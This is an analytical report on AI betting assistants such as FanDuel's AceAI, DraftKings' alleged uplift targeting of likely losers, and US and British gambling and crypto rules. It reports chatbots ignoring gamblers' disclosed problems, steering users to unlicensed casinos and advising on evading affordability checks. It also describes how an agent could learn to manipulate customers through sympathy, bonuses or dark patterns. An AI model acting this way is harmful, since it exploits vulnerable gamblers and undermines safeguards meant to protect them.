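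Convenience may matter more than either. Finding four player bets in an app's menus takes time, and each search gives the customer a chance to stop. In a chat, the customer can add the fourth leg by typing a few words. At −110, that leg roughly doubles the advertised payout per dollar bet, from $6.96 to $13.28, and the customer can easily overlook what it costs. AceAI could explain this in one sentence: "Adding this leg cuts your chance of winning from one in eight to one in sixteen and raises the average cost of your $10 bet from $1.30 to $1.70."

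Typing isn't easier for everyone, though. In Back and colleagues' trading game, people asked a chatbot for advice less often than they pressed a button for it. Regular bettors who know the menus may find AceAI slower than tapping, so any effect could fall mostly on beginners.

### Assistants that don't take bets

FanDuel's parent, Flutter, has made bet building part of its commercial plan. The *FLUT Q4 2025 Earnings Call* lists "more intuitive bet building" among the experiences Flutter wants to offer in the United States. Its chief executive, Peter Jackson, later included better same-game parlays in a push to raise engagement and retention, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Shakeup, ‘Improvement Plan’ Overshadow Flutter Earnings Beat*. These plans cover the whole app, so they show what FanDuel stands to gain from an easy parlay builder but not how it trained AceAI.

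Other companies sell betting advice without taking the bets. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes several:

| Assistant | What it does | How the company earns money |
|---|---|---|
| AceAI (FanDuel) | Finds statistics and builds bet slips | Keeps losing stakes |
| MonsterGPT (Monster.bet) | Answers questions, predicts winners and tracks the customer's bets | $77 a month |
| Rithmm | Lets customers create prediction models, often for individual players' performance | From $30 a month |
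| Sire | Places bets automatically from a crypto wallet | Sells shares in a pool of bets, whose owners divide any profits |

A subscription company doesn't profit when a customer loses a bet, and customers who win are more likely to renew. But it needs customers to keep betting, and its fee gives them a reason to bet more. Suppose someone stakes $500 a month on even-chance bets at −110 and loses about $23 on average. Unless MonsterGPT's predictions helped, its fee would raise that loss to about $100. To break even, the customer would have to win about 60% of their bets, compared with 52.4% without the fee. At $5,000 a month, they would have to win only 53.2%, so a customer who believes in the predictions can most easily justify the subscription by staking more.

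A sportsbook can also lose business when its customers lose too often. FanDuel's revenue rose 33% in the last quarter of 2025, while the amount staked barely grew. *FanDuel Q4 Handle Growth Slows, But The Reason Isn’t Prediction Markets* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports Jackson's explanation that some NFL bettors had lost so often that they gave up. This is plausible because parlays use up a customer's money faster. A customer who deposits $100 and bets until it is gone will stake an average of about $2,200 in total at a hold of 4.5%, but only about $590 at 17%. FanDuel earns $100 in both cases, but the customer who prefers parlays gets about a quarter as much betting for the money and may not come back. That risk would give a company a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from adding legs.

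### Spotting a gambling problem in a chat

When FanDuel launched AceAI, it also presented the chatbot as a way to detect signs of problem gambling. Daily Racing Form reports that AceAI would direct customers showing these signs to resources, including FanDuel's responsible-gambling site, and alert the employees who monitor problem gambling. How much this helps depends on how many customers with gambling problems AceAI identifies.

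Published tests of similar technology suggest that it would miss many. Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, trained a language model to find signs of problem gambling in posts on a German gambling forum. Of the posts it flagged, 95% contained such signs. Its F1 score, which combines that accuracy with the share of relevant posts found, was 0.71. This implies that it found only about 57% of the relevant posts. A request to add Tatum to a parlay reveals very little, whereas people on a forum often describe their troubles at length.

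FanDuel also has each customer's betting and deposit records. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes how Auer and Griffiths used such records from an online casino to predict which players would report gambling problems. Their better model would rank a player with a problem as riskier than a player without one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model could help staff decide whose account to review first, but a chatbot that relied on it alone would approach many people who had no problem and miss many who did.

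Firms can also use the same records to encourage betting. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, warns in the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* that a firm could use models built to detect harm to find the customers who respond most to promotions. DraftKings reportedly uses machine learning to aim promotions at customers with a history of losing, according to MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026).

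Detecting a customer's problem helps only if something useful follows. FanDuel reported that in late 2025, use of My Spend, a dashboard that shows customers their spending, was 41.9%, while use of deposit limits was 4.5%. A chatbot that can fill in a bet slip could presumably also fill in a deposit limit, which would probably help a worried customer more than a link.

### How chatbots answer people with gambling problems

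No public test covers AceAI's replies to people with gambling problems, so the evidence comes from general-purpose chatbots. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, by Kasra Ghaharian of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and co-authors, examined GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024. The researchers wrote nine prompts based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard screening questionnaire, and gave each one to both models.

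Twenty-three treatment professionals, with more than 17,000 hours of combined experience, then chose the better reply to each prompt without knowing which model had written it. Llama received more votes on seven of the nine prompts. The professionals' comments matter more than this ranking, because the better of two replies can still be bad. They said some replies encouraged people to continue gambling, while others were too long or easy to misread. They judged only isolated replies, so the study can't show what happens when a customer mentions a problem and then goes back to talking about tonight's match.

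In 2025, a CNET reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports-betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave betting tips without acknowledging the earlier question, according to Tulane University's *CNET: I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025). Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, told CNET that the repeated requests for tips had probably outweighed the single mention of a problem.

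This was one reporter's informal test, and the explanation is a guess about how the models work internally. If that guess is right, the danger is greater in a betting app, where nearly every message is about betting. To avoid relying on the model's attention, the app could record the disclosure in the customer's account and switch off bet building until a trained employee has spoken to them.

Tests in 2026 used newer chatbots and had a different aim, to see whether the chatbots would send people to illegal gambling sites. In March, Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* found that several would. ChatGPT listed casinos outside Gamstop, the UK's scheme for self-exclusion (a customer's binding request to be shut out of gambling for a set period), but warned users to do their own safety checks. Claude was the least likely to name unlicensed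 operators. Only two of the five chatbots mentioned support for gambling addiction, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, and some gave advice on evading checks meant to flag people who gamble more than they can afford.

A Dutch test of ten AI assistants in August and September produced similar results. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that all ten named at least one operator without a Dutch licence, and that some implied such sites were legal. The KSA is the Dutch gambling regulator.

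Someone who asks for a casino outside Gamstop may well have excluded themselves and changed their mind, so the request is a warning sign. These results also show that FanDuel can do only so much alone, since a customer whom AceAI refuses can ask a general chatbot the same question. A licensed sportsbook, unlike a general chatbot, knows which customers have asked it to close their accounts. Ghaharian told the Washington Examiner that regulators could require safety evaluations of language models that talk to gambling customers.

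### What would show AceAI's effect on betting

No public trial shows whether AceAI makes people bet more, choose longer parlays or chase losses. FanDuel's published totals don't show this either, because luck in a few matches could easily hide any effect of a chatbot. The company's margin in Massachusetts was 11.79% between October 2025 and April 2026, but monthly figures ranged from 7.54% to 13.46%. Comparing AceAI users with other customers would also be misleading, because keen bettors are more likely to try a new betting tool.

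FanDuel could settle much of this by giving AceAI to a random group of customers and withholding it from another. If it chose the first 1% at random, it may already have the data. The comparison should include everyone who was offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it, and should cover:

- the number of bets and the total staked
- the number of legs in each bet and the share of money staked on parlays
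- the average loss implied by the odds, which is less affected by luck than actual losses
- deposits and the time to the next bet after a loss
- how often AceAI chose a leg that the customer hadn't named

Adding a third group that uses an equally capable button-based parlay builder would test whether conversation itself makes a difference. Comparing friendly and plain versions of AceAI would isolate the effect of warmth.

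The groups would have to be large because a few customers bet far more than the rest. Suppose monthly stakes average $200 with a standard deviation of $1,000. A trial would need about 157,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase. Academic researchers can't recruit that many people, but FanDuel has enough customers. In October 2026, as lawmakers questioned its marketing, the company released data that emphasised small and infrequent bets, according to Covers' *FanDuel Shares Betting Data Amid Marketing Scrutiny* (2026). Readers can't judge AceAI's effect from a typical customer's small bets unless FanDuel also reports what similar customers bet without it.

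## DraftKings' prediction models and the state response

DraftKings, FanDuel's main US rival, has reportedly tried to predict which customers would lose more after receiving a bonus than the bonus cost the company. The New York Times published this allegation on 19 September 2026, along with others about prediction models used to decide who gets an offer. These models don't talk with customers, but a betting company could give a conversational agent the same scores and target.

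### What former employees described

The Times interviewed about 40 former DraftKings employees and drew on internal research documents and messages, according to the Taiwanese news report *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026). Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, made the most detailed allegation. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), an article openly hostile to the industry, quotes his account at length.

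A 2023 model for DraftKings' online casino steered bonuses toward the players predicted to lose the most per promotion, according to Tupikova (2026), in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model*. Data scientists had trained the model on past data. Butts, who tested it on real customers, described the core question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" Each week, the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score called "elasticity", an economist's term for how strongly one thing responds to another. Customers with below-average scores were due to receive fewer incentives.

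Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers. They said the company did not add any protections in response.

Another team worked on a model to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. One member, Jake Shannin, said that even simple rules predicted who would need an intervention better than guessing did. The team planned to present its model in early 2025 to officials including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was called off on the day it was scheduled. According to two former employees, DraftKings also shelved two other attempts to build such a model.

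### How an uplift model chooses a customer

Butts's description fits what data scientists call an uplift model, which predicts how much an action will change someone's behaviour. For a casino bonus, the formula is:

**uplift = expected loss with the bonus − expected loss without it**

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben play casino games where the house keeps 5% of the money staked. Ana stakes $1,000 a week whether or not she gets a bonus. Ben usually stakes $200, but a $20 bonus would lead him to play several more sessions and stake $1,200 of his own money.

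| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weekly loss without a bonus | $50 | $10 |
| Expected weekly loss with a $20 bonus | $50 | $60 |
| Uplift | $0 | $50 |
| Company's gain after paying for the bonus | −$20 | $30 |

A model that predicted only losses would rank Ana first, because she normally loses five times as much as Ben. Under an uplift model, Ben would get the bonus, because Ana would play just as much without it. A bargain hunter who spends the $20 and stops wouldn't get it either. The top-ranked customers are those who accept a bonus and then keep playing with their own money. Some can afford the extra play and enjoy it, while others are chasing losses, and both could have the same score.

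A company has to estimate uplift by comparing many customers, ideally after giving the bonus to a random half. If staff used to send bonuses to people who were about to gamble more anyway, a model trained on those promotions can give high scores to keen gamblers rather than persuadable ones. It is unclear how well DraftKings' model avoided this problem.

Uplift is closely related to induced risk-taking, so a company with a reliable uplift model has a dollar estimate of how much its promotions add to each customer's losses. A regulator could ask for the same kind of estimate to learn how a promotion or chatbot affects customers.

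### DraftKings' denial and the lawsuit

Kalani told the Times that DraftKings' tools were no different from the marketing tools other companies use. 方 reports that Paul Brodeur, a Massachusetts gambling commissioner, called the report disturbing but noted that such technology is common in consumer businesses. The technique may be the same, but a shoe shop that sends a coupon to a persuadable customer sells another pair of shoes, while a casino profits from a bonus only if the customer loses more than the bonus cost.

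Kalani replied that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. That fairly describes many customers, but a model that ranks people by their extra losses can't identify those betting within their means unless the company also gives it information about what they can afford.

In November, DraftKings answered questions from three Democratic lawmakers about its VIP programme and its use of AI. Tupikova (2026) reports in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* that the company denied targeting customers who were likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue. The denial might be literally true even if DraftKings used an uplift model, because such a model predicts who will respond to a bonus, not who will lose the most. Figures on how much customers with high and low model scores later lost would help settle the dispute.

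A proposed class action reached federal court in Massachusetts at the end of September. It alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them with promotions, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. The allegations are unproven, and a judge would have to certify the class before the case could proceed on behalf of other customers. DraftKings denies wrongdoing, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026).

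The accusations extend beyond DraftKings. The day after the Times investigation, a former FanDuel employee told CBS News that the company used customer data to find people taking a break from gambling and tempt them back. According to Defector, the president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group, responded that problem gamblers are few and that customers can set their own limits.

### From a score to a conversation

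None of these allegations involves a chatbot. In a job advertisement for a promotions analyst, DraftKings says the aim is to "deliver the right offer to the right customer at the right time". A prediction model can help with that, but the offer is usually a fixed message. An agent with Ben's score in its instructions could also adapt its wording to what he wrote. If Ben wrote that he was tired and $80 down, the agent could express sympathy and then mention that he had a bonus waiting.

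A company could also train an agent to increase uplift by rewarding it whenever customers who talked to it later lost more than similar customers who hadn't. The agent might then learn to offer sympathy, praise or reminders of a near miss.

Sportsbooks already pay people to give some customers this kind of attention. They assign VIP hosts to gamblers based on how much they bet, and offer credits to bring the most valued ones back, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025). At PointsBet, VIPs made up 0.5% of customers but generated more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020. The average VIP therefore generated over 460 times as much revenue as the average non-VIP.

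These figures explain why companies spend money on hosts for so few customers. They don't show that the hosts caused the betting, because people become VIPs by betting heavily. An agent would cost far less than a human host, so a company could offer a friendly host to everyone.

### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes a ten-week test of whether DraftKings would stop a customer who showed signs of trouble. Jake Pearson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, placed the bets and lost $10,000. He began as a casual $40 bettor and worked up to $1,500 on a single game. He jumped from basketball to live Czech table tennis, and made 64 tennis bets in one two-hour session. In a single weekend he played 500 rounds of online blackjack, which accounted for about half of all his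 bets.

About a week into the test, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by placing bigger bets to win back his losses. The next day, DraftKings emailed him an invitation to try out for its VIP programme. His first responsible-gambling prompt arrived after he had lost thousands of dollars, and DraftKings sent it because the law required it, not because of how he was betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting. He received other prompts to slow down, but he also received promotions, including one during the tennis session that offered to boost his winnings.

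DraftKings has argued that its responsible-gambling system provides adequate safeguards. According to Pearson (2026), in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*, the company says it already follows the thresholds New Jersey uses to flag at-risk customers. Pearson's experience is compatible with that claim, because one threshold is a deposit of more than $10,000 in a day, which someone who lost $10,000 over ten weeks would probably never reach.

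One account isn't enough to determine why DraftKings sent the VIP invitation. The reason may have been how much Pearson staked, in which case a steady bettor with the same total would have received one too. Testers would need several accounts that stake equal totals, with only half of them raising their bets after losses. Pearson was also playing a role, so his decision to ignore the prompts is weak evidence of how a real customer would respond.

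*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) describes Joe Early, a customer who is recovering from a gambling addiction. He staked more than $1 million over two years and lost more than $100,000. Soon after he joined, a DraftKings representative invited him three times to try the VIP programme, and he eventually reached its second-highest level.

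DraftKings said it had sent Early hundreds of responsible-gambling messages. He doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and suggested this was partly because "you're getting pummeled with promos at the same time". Early believes the VIP programme fuelled his addiction, although nobody can know how much he would have lost without it. His account suggests that counting safety messages is a poor way to judge a system. An agent could add to that count by putting a caution and a bonus in the same reply.

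In 2024, Jason Robins, DraftKings' chief executive, rejected the argument that AI could make betting more addictive, saying "There is some onus on the individual" (Burleigh, 2024, *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive*). Customers bear some responsibility for their bets, but they can't take account of a score that the company doesn't disclose.

### Designs that make the next bet easier

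Betting apps can also encourage more gambling without predicting anything about the customer. Scientific American's *How 'Dark Patterns' in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling* describes a 2022 audit of ten gambling apps available in the UK. The audit identified common features that could cause harm, and an agent could reproduce many of them in conversation:

| Feature in the apps | How an agent could do the same |
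|---|---|
| A default stake or deposit above the minimum | Propose $25 when the customer hasn't named an amount |
| A prompt to bet again straight after a bet | End every confirmation with another suggestion |
| No display of how much the customer is losing | Discuss the next match without mentioning tonight's losses |
| Bets and deposits that take one click | Fill in the slip and ask only for a "yes" |
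| Messages that stress urgency | Warn that a bonus expires in ten minutes |
| Safety tools that are hard to find | Answer a request for a deposit limit with a link to a long menu |

An audit can record which features exist, but it doesn't compare what people bet with and without them. The regulators' trading experiments made that comparison, and some features that looked persuasive had little effect. The audit is therefore more useful as a checklist for inspecting an agent than as a measure of harm.

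Lia Nower of Rutgers University and her colleagues analyse every sports bet placed in New Jersey each year, and have found that only about 1% to 4% of customers under 25 use any of the safety features. Nower suggests that features such as deposit limits should apply unless a customer opts out.

Joe Maloney, speaking for the American Gaming Association trade group, told Scientific American that added friction can drive customers away, including to illegal operators with slicker apps. That is a reasonable objection to long delays or repeated checks, but a weak one to a running total of losses, because a total wouldn't slow anyone down.

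### Massachusetts asks questions and Maine watches

Five days after the Times investigation, Jordan Maynard, who chairs the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, directed staff to look into sportsbooks' use of AI. A letter dated 9 October gave every licensed operator until 3 November to answer in writing, according to *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (Mullan, 2026).

The letter defines AI broadly, as any system that uses data, statistical methods or machine learning to make recommendations or influence decisions about customers, bets or promotions, even if a person reviews the results. That would include an elasticity score and a bet-building chatbot such as AceAI. But answering was voluntary, and the commission promised to keep the answers confidential, so they may help it write a policy but not help the public check DraftKings' denial.

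Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos wouldn't add one, according to Tupikova's *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (2026). The state's regulator says it is monitoring the use of AI "locally and nationally".

### Would New York's rule reach a chatbot?

New York, the largest sports-betting market in the country, has gone further. Its Gaming Commission consulted on draft rules from 30 March to 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Gaming Commission opened consultation on regulation on responsible gaming practices*, 2026) and formally proposed two rules on 9 October. One would require sportsbooks to identify at-risk customers and check in with them, and the other would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or bets. According to *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (Tupikova, 2026), the AI rule would apply to every gambling licensee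 in the state, not only sportsbooks. Neither rule is in force yet.

According to Gaming Intelligence, the March draft would restrict the use of AI to offer customers "personalized promotions or suggested wagers or wager amounts". If the final rule keeps this wording, it could apply to a chatbot as follows:

| Customer's message | What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "How many points did Tatum score last night?" | Looks up the answer | Allowed |
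| "Put Jackson and Tatum in a parlay" | Fills in the bet the customer described | Probably allowed |
| "Build me a good parlay for tonight" | Chooses the outcomes | Probably barred |
| "How much should I bet?" | Proposes $25 | Almost certainly barred |
| "I'm putting $500 on the Celtics" | Praises the pick | Probably allowed |

The third case depends partly on whether "personalized" describes the suggested bets as well as the promotions. If it does, a company could argue that it is allowed to suggest the same parlay to everyone. It could also argue that an agent answering a request isn't "offering" anything. Both arguments would be hard to defend if the agent used the customer's betting history to choose the outcomes.

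The last case shows that the rule, like Regulation Best Interest, offers little protection against an agent that praises customers' own ideas. If the rule defined AI narrowly, a company could also avoid it by replacing its model with a simple instruction to send a bonus to anyone who lost $500 last week. The Massachusetts definition, which includes statistical methods, would be harder to avoid.

The March draft of New York's other rule listed 11 triggers for contacting a customer, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*. Some involve large sums, such as depositing more than $100,000 or betting more than $1 million in three months. Others are patterns of behaviour, such as cancelling three withdrawals in ten days or spending at least 50% more time in the app than in the previous two weeks. The sportsbook would first send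 the customer information about its safety tools, then require them to watch a video. At the third stage, it would suspend the account until the customer had spoken to its head of responsible gambling.

The thresholds are high enough to miss many people in serious trouble. Fischer, a psychiatrist who sued DraftKings over its VIP programme, says she deposited more than $208,000 in the first three months of 2023, about twice the threshold (Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addict*). But Early's bets averaged only about $125,000 a quarter, an eighth of the amount that would have triggered contact, and Pearson's losses were smaller still. The behavioural triggers would have been more likely to catch both men.

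None of the 11 triggers depends on what a customer says. If a customer told an agent that they had borrowed money to bet, the sportsbook would have to respond only if it treated the message as a warning sign under a more general part of the draft. A rule written for betting records leaves out some of the best evidence of harm, which companies can now get from customers' conversations with agents.

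New York's approach follows New Jersey's, which became mandatory in October. According to *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory* (Tupikova, 2026), the state wrote ten triggers into its regulations but softened its original draft. Pearson reports that a leading advocate of stricter regulation dismissed New York's proposals as "the appearance of reform". Brian O'Dwyer, who chairs the New York commission, said it would solve the problem if the industry didn't, and that the industry might not like the commission's solution.

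### Broader bans in Congress and Illinois

The SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in 2024, would restrict AI more severely. The campaign site GamblingHarm.org compares it with state bills in *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two Illinois bills take different approaches, one aimed at how companies use AI and the other at the data they collect:

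| Proposal | Tracking individual customers | Personalised offers | Bets created by AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York rule | AI allowed to look for harm | Barred | Suggested bets barred | Formally proposed in October 2026 |
| SAFE Bet Act | AI barred | Barred | Barred | Pending in late 2025 |
| Illinois SB 2398 | AI barred | Barred, including offers aimed at groups | Barred, including bets on moments within a game | Stalled in 2025 |
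| Illinois HB 1565 | Bars collecting data to predict how someone will gamble | No separate ban | No separate ban | Stalled in 2025 |

The SAFE Bet Act would also require deposit limits and checks on whether customers can afford their bets. Both would apply whether a person, an app or an agent encouraged the bet.

The bans on AI-created bets might not cover every chatbot. They clearly cover a new kind of bet that a model designs, such as one on the next pitch, but a parlay that an agent assembles from existing bets is less clearly a new product. New York's reference to "suggested wagers" applies more directly to such parlays.

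The larger difference is over tracking. Read literally, the SAFE Bet Act and SB 2398 would stop a sportsbook from using AI to track a customer's bets, even to look for signs of addiction. HB 1565 might do the same, because predicting who will develop a problem involves predicting how they will gamble. New York's draft avoids this by restricting what companies may do with the technology. That would be harder to enforce than a ban on tracking, because a regulator would have to check how each company uses its data.

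### Can the same data protect customers?

The industry argues that customers want personalisation and benefit from it. Maloney told Scientific American that people who aren't interested in tennis don't want to see the Australian Open. Maynard, the Massachusetts regulator, has argued that if operators can use the technology to target bettors, they can also use it to "promote healthy behaviors".

DraftKings' decision on its harm models weakens this argument. Kalani said company leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because "it wasn't evidence-based", and that the existing system was better. According to Butts, though, the company was willing to use real customers to test a model that predicted responses to promotions. It could have tested the harm models in a similar way.

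Kalani's concern about evidence still deserves an answer, because harm is harder to predict than a response to a bonus. A company knows within days whether a bonus led to more betting, but it may never learn that a customer has borrowed from relatives. False alarms are also common when few people have a gambling problem. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 customers have one, and a model flags 60% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 people with a problem and 19,400 without one, so about one in twelve alerts would be correct.

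That would be far too inaccurate for closing accounts, but it might be good enough for withholding bonuses, since a wrongly flagged customer would lose only a promotion. A sportsbook could likewise prevent an agent from mentioning bonuses or suggesting bets to anyone the model had flagged.

Anything more intensive needs staff. *Sports Betting Sites Make It All Too Easy to Lose Everything* reports that PointsBet was handling nearly $3 billion a year in bets across 14 states when its responsible-gambling manager, Teresa Fiore, told the reporter her team was "just me". The company later hired one analyst to help her. If two people each reviewed 20 alerts a day, the 21,200 alerts in the example would take them more than two years of working days.

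## Britain's limits on gambling and crypto sales

A limit built into a product works without anyone reviewing alerts. In Great Britain, an online slot game can't accept more than £5 a spin, whatever the customer's record. The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting and casino companies, enforces this and many other limits, and the FCA restricts how firms sell crypto to the public. Both regulators wrote most of these rules with screens and buttons in mind. Some would apply to a conversational agent as written, but an agent could follow the wording of others and still persuade a customer to go ahead despite the safeguards they require.

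### The duty to notice trouble

The broadest gambling rule is the Gambling Commission's provision 3.4.3, which covers companies' contact with online customers. Most of it took effect on 12 September 2022. Companies must monitor every account from the day it opens, act when they see signs of harm, and check whether the action helped. A company that breaks the rule can lose its licence.

The signs licensed companies must look for include spending, time spent gambling, use of tools such as deposit limits, and contact from the customer. Contact matters most for an agent because, unlike New York's draft triggers, it would probably cover a customer who types "I borrowed money for this". The licensed company remains responsible for monitoring even if it rents the chatbot from a supplier.

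If the signs are strong, the company must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses. It must automate this response, have staff review each case, and let the customer contest the decision. Each company decides what counts as "strong". It is also unclear from the rule whether an agent's proposal of a bet during a chat counts as marketing.

The rule also sets a minimum number of interactions, in line with the published rate of problem gambling for the activity. At a rate of 3%, a company with 100,000 customers would need about 3,000 interactions. Two employees who each held 20 proper conversations a day would take 75 working days. An agent could add "Remember to take breaks" to 3,000 chats in a morning and suggest a bet after each reminder.

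That would meet the minimum, but the company must also find out how each interaction affected the customer's behaviour. The Commission has faulted a company that didn't do this and so couldn't tell whether customers needed more help.

Companies must also evaluate their overall approach, for example by running trials. Such trials would be close to the experiment FanDuel could run on AceAI, but the duty concerns measures that protect customers. A company could therefore test its agent's warnings without testing whether the agent's suggestions make people bet more.

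### Limits on money and speed

The Gambling Commission also requires a financial vulnerability check when a customer's deposits minus withdrawals pass a threshold within 30 days. The threshold was £500 from 30 August 2024 and fell to £150 on 28 February 2025. Someone who deposits £400 and withdraws £260 has a net deposit of £140, so no check is due.

The check covers only public records such as bankruptcy orders and county court judgments, according to CMS's *Gambling White Paper Consultations*, and the Gambling Commission decided that companies needn't consider a customer's postcode or job title. Joe Early, the DraftKings customer who lost more than $100,000 in two years, would have crossed the threshold quickly, but a check would have found nothing unless he already had a record of serious debt. Companies also don't have to repeat a check within 12 months, so a customer who passes in January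 and loses their job in March could go unnoticed until the next year.

The Gambling Commission acknowledged that some academics and people with experience of gambling harm wanted companies to check everyone at registration, but it chose a spending threshold instead. It has also piloted a more detailed financial risk assessment, which it plans to introduce only if the checks don't inconvenience customers, according to SBC News' *Legal Eye Summer 2024* (2024). The law firm Wiggin reports that the pilot's third stage had ended by May 2025 and analysis continued into that summer.

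Online slots have firmer limits. A £5 stake limit for all adults began on 9 April 2025, followed by a £2 limit for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. Games must also start at least 2.5 seconds apart, according to Prowess' *New Stake Limit Guidance Provides More Protection For Online Players*.

Together, these limits cap how quickly a customer can lose. A new spin every 2.5 seconds comes to 1,440 an hour. If an invented slot game keeps 5% of the money staked, the expected loss is:

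| Stake per spin | Staked in an hour | Expected hourly loss |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | £2,880 | £144 |
| £5 | £7,200 | £360 |
| £20 (no longer allowed) | £28,800 | £1,440 |

Unlike Robinhood's limit on each trade, the British rules restrict both the amount and the pace. However, £360 an hour is still a lot of money, and neither limit ends the session.

The Commission banned autoplay on slots in October 2021, so the customer has to start each spin. In January 2025, it extended the ban to other online casino games and required at least five seconds per game for most of them. A casino's own agent would almost certainly break the ban if it accepted the instruction "keep spinning until I'm £50 up". The ban is harder to apply to a customer's own agent, which could tap the spin button 1,440 times an hour, and the casino would appear to have asked for a fresh decision each time.

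Neither the stake limit nor the minimum speed applies to sports betting, so a British version of AceAI could build an eight-leg parlay without breaking either rule.

### Bonuses, marketing and self-exclusion

Since 19 January 2026, Britain has barred gambling companies from requiring customers to stake more than ten times a bonus before they withdraw their winnings. For a £10 bonus on a game that keeps 5% of stakes, a requirement of ten times the bonus means staking £100 and losing £5 on average, while 50 times would mean staking £500 and losing £25, more than the bonus was worth. Companies also can't require customers to use more than one type of product, such as sports betting and slots, to earn a single bonus.

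Since 1 May 2025, customers have been able to choose which kinds of gambling a company may market to them and through which channels. A football bettor can agree to emails about betting but refuse texts about casino games. The rule clearly applies when an AI agent sends the first message. If the customer starts the chat, the company could argue that a reply mentioning roulette is customer service rather than marketing.

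Since 31 October 2025, companies have also had to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, but customers can decline. Gamstop, the national self-exclusion scheme, is more binding once somebody joins. All licensed online companies have had to take part since 31 March 2020, and customers can exclude themselves from all of them, including any betting agents those companies run, for six months, a year or five years.

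### A day's wait to buy crypto

The FCA's rules for marketing crypto took effect on 8 October 2023. They don't ban sales to the public, but someone buying from a firm for the first time has to get through several steps:

- **Risk warnings:** Adverts must tell people not to invest unless they are prepared to lose all their money. A personal warning also asks how the customer would feel about losing what they are about to invest.
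- **Client categorization:** Customers declare what kind of investor they are. Most ordinary customers must state that they won't put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments such as crypto.
- **Appropriateness test:** The firm must assess whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks.
- **Cooling-off period:** The customer must wait at least 24 hours before going ahead.

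The rules also ban incentives to invest, such as bonuses for new customers or for recruiting a friend. A firm that offered free bitcoin in the way Robinhood once offered free shares in Massachusetts would clearly breach this ban.

The wait should help most when the impulse fades quickly. Someone who decides to buy £2,000 of bitcoin late on a Sunday, after a 15% rise, can't complete the purchase until late on Monday. But the wait applies only to their first purchase from that firm, so on Tuesday they could buy another £5,000 worth without waiting.

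The 10% limit depends on what the customer declares. Someone who declares net assets of £20,000 could invest £2,000, but the firm can't verify that figure from a form alone. A chat with an agent might reveal that the customer has only £5,000, which would give the firm reason to doubt the declaration if the agent passed the information on. Firms could use such chats to check declarations better than they can with a form alone.

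### Foreseeable harm

The FCA's Consumer Duty could cover much more of an agent's conversation with a customer than any of these steps. Since 31 July 2023, it has required firms with products on sale to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Unlike Regulation Best Interest, the Duty applies even when no recommendation is made. A firm could therefore breach it if its agent praised a customer's plan to put their savings into a single volatile share, even if the plan was the customer's own idea.

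*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance commissioned by the FCA's board, identifies personalised deceptive design as a distinctive risk. An interface might seem neutral while the firm optimises it for engagement, sales or revenue. Firms could also learn which prompts work best on each customer and adapt them in real time, essentially applying an uplift model within a conversation.

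Mills finds the Duty straightforward to apply when customers use AI to help them make decisions, but harder to apply as they hand decisions over to it. Customers may not understand the thousands of small choices an agent makes, and agreeing once may not be enough when the agent keeps acting. They could also suffer losses before they notice a problem. A Robinhood Loop with confirmation switched off would raise all three difficulties.

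The review doesn't treat taking more risk as bad in itself. It cites FCA survey data in which 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest held all or most of it in cash. An agent that helped some of them invest sensibly would serve the Duty's purpose. Mills also suggests that an independent agent, set up by the customer rather than a firm, could filter out manipulative prompts.

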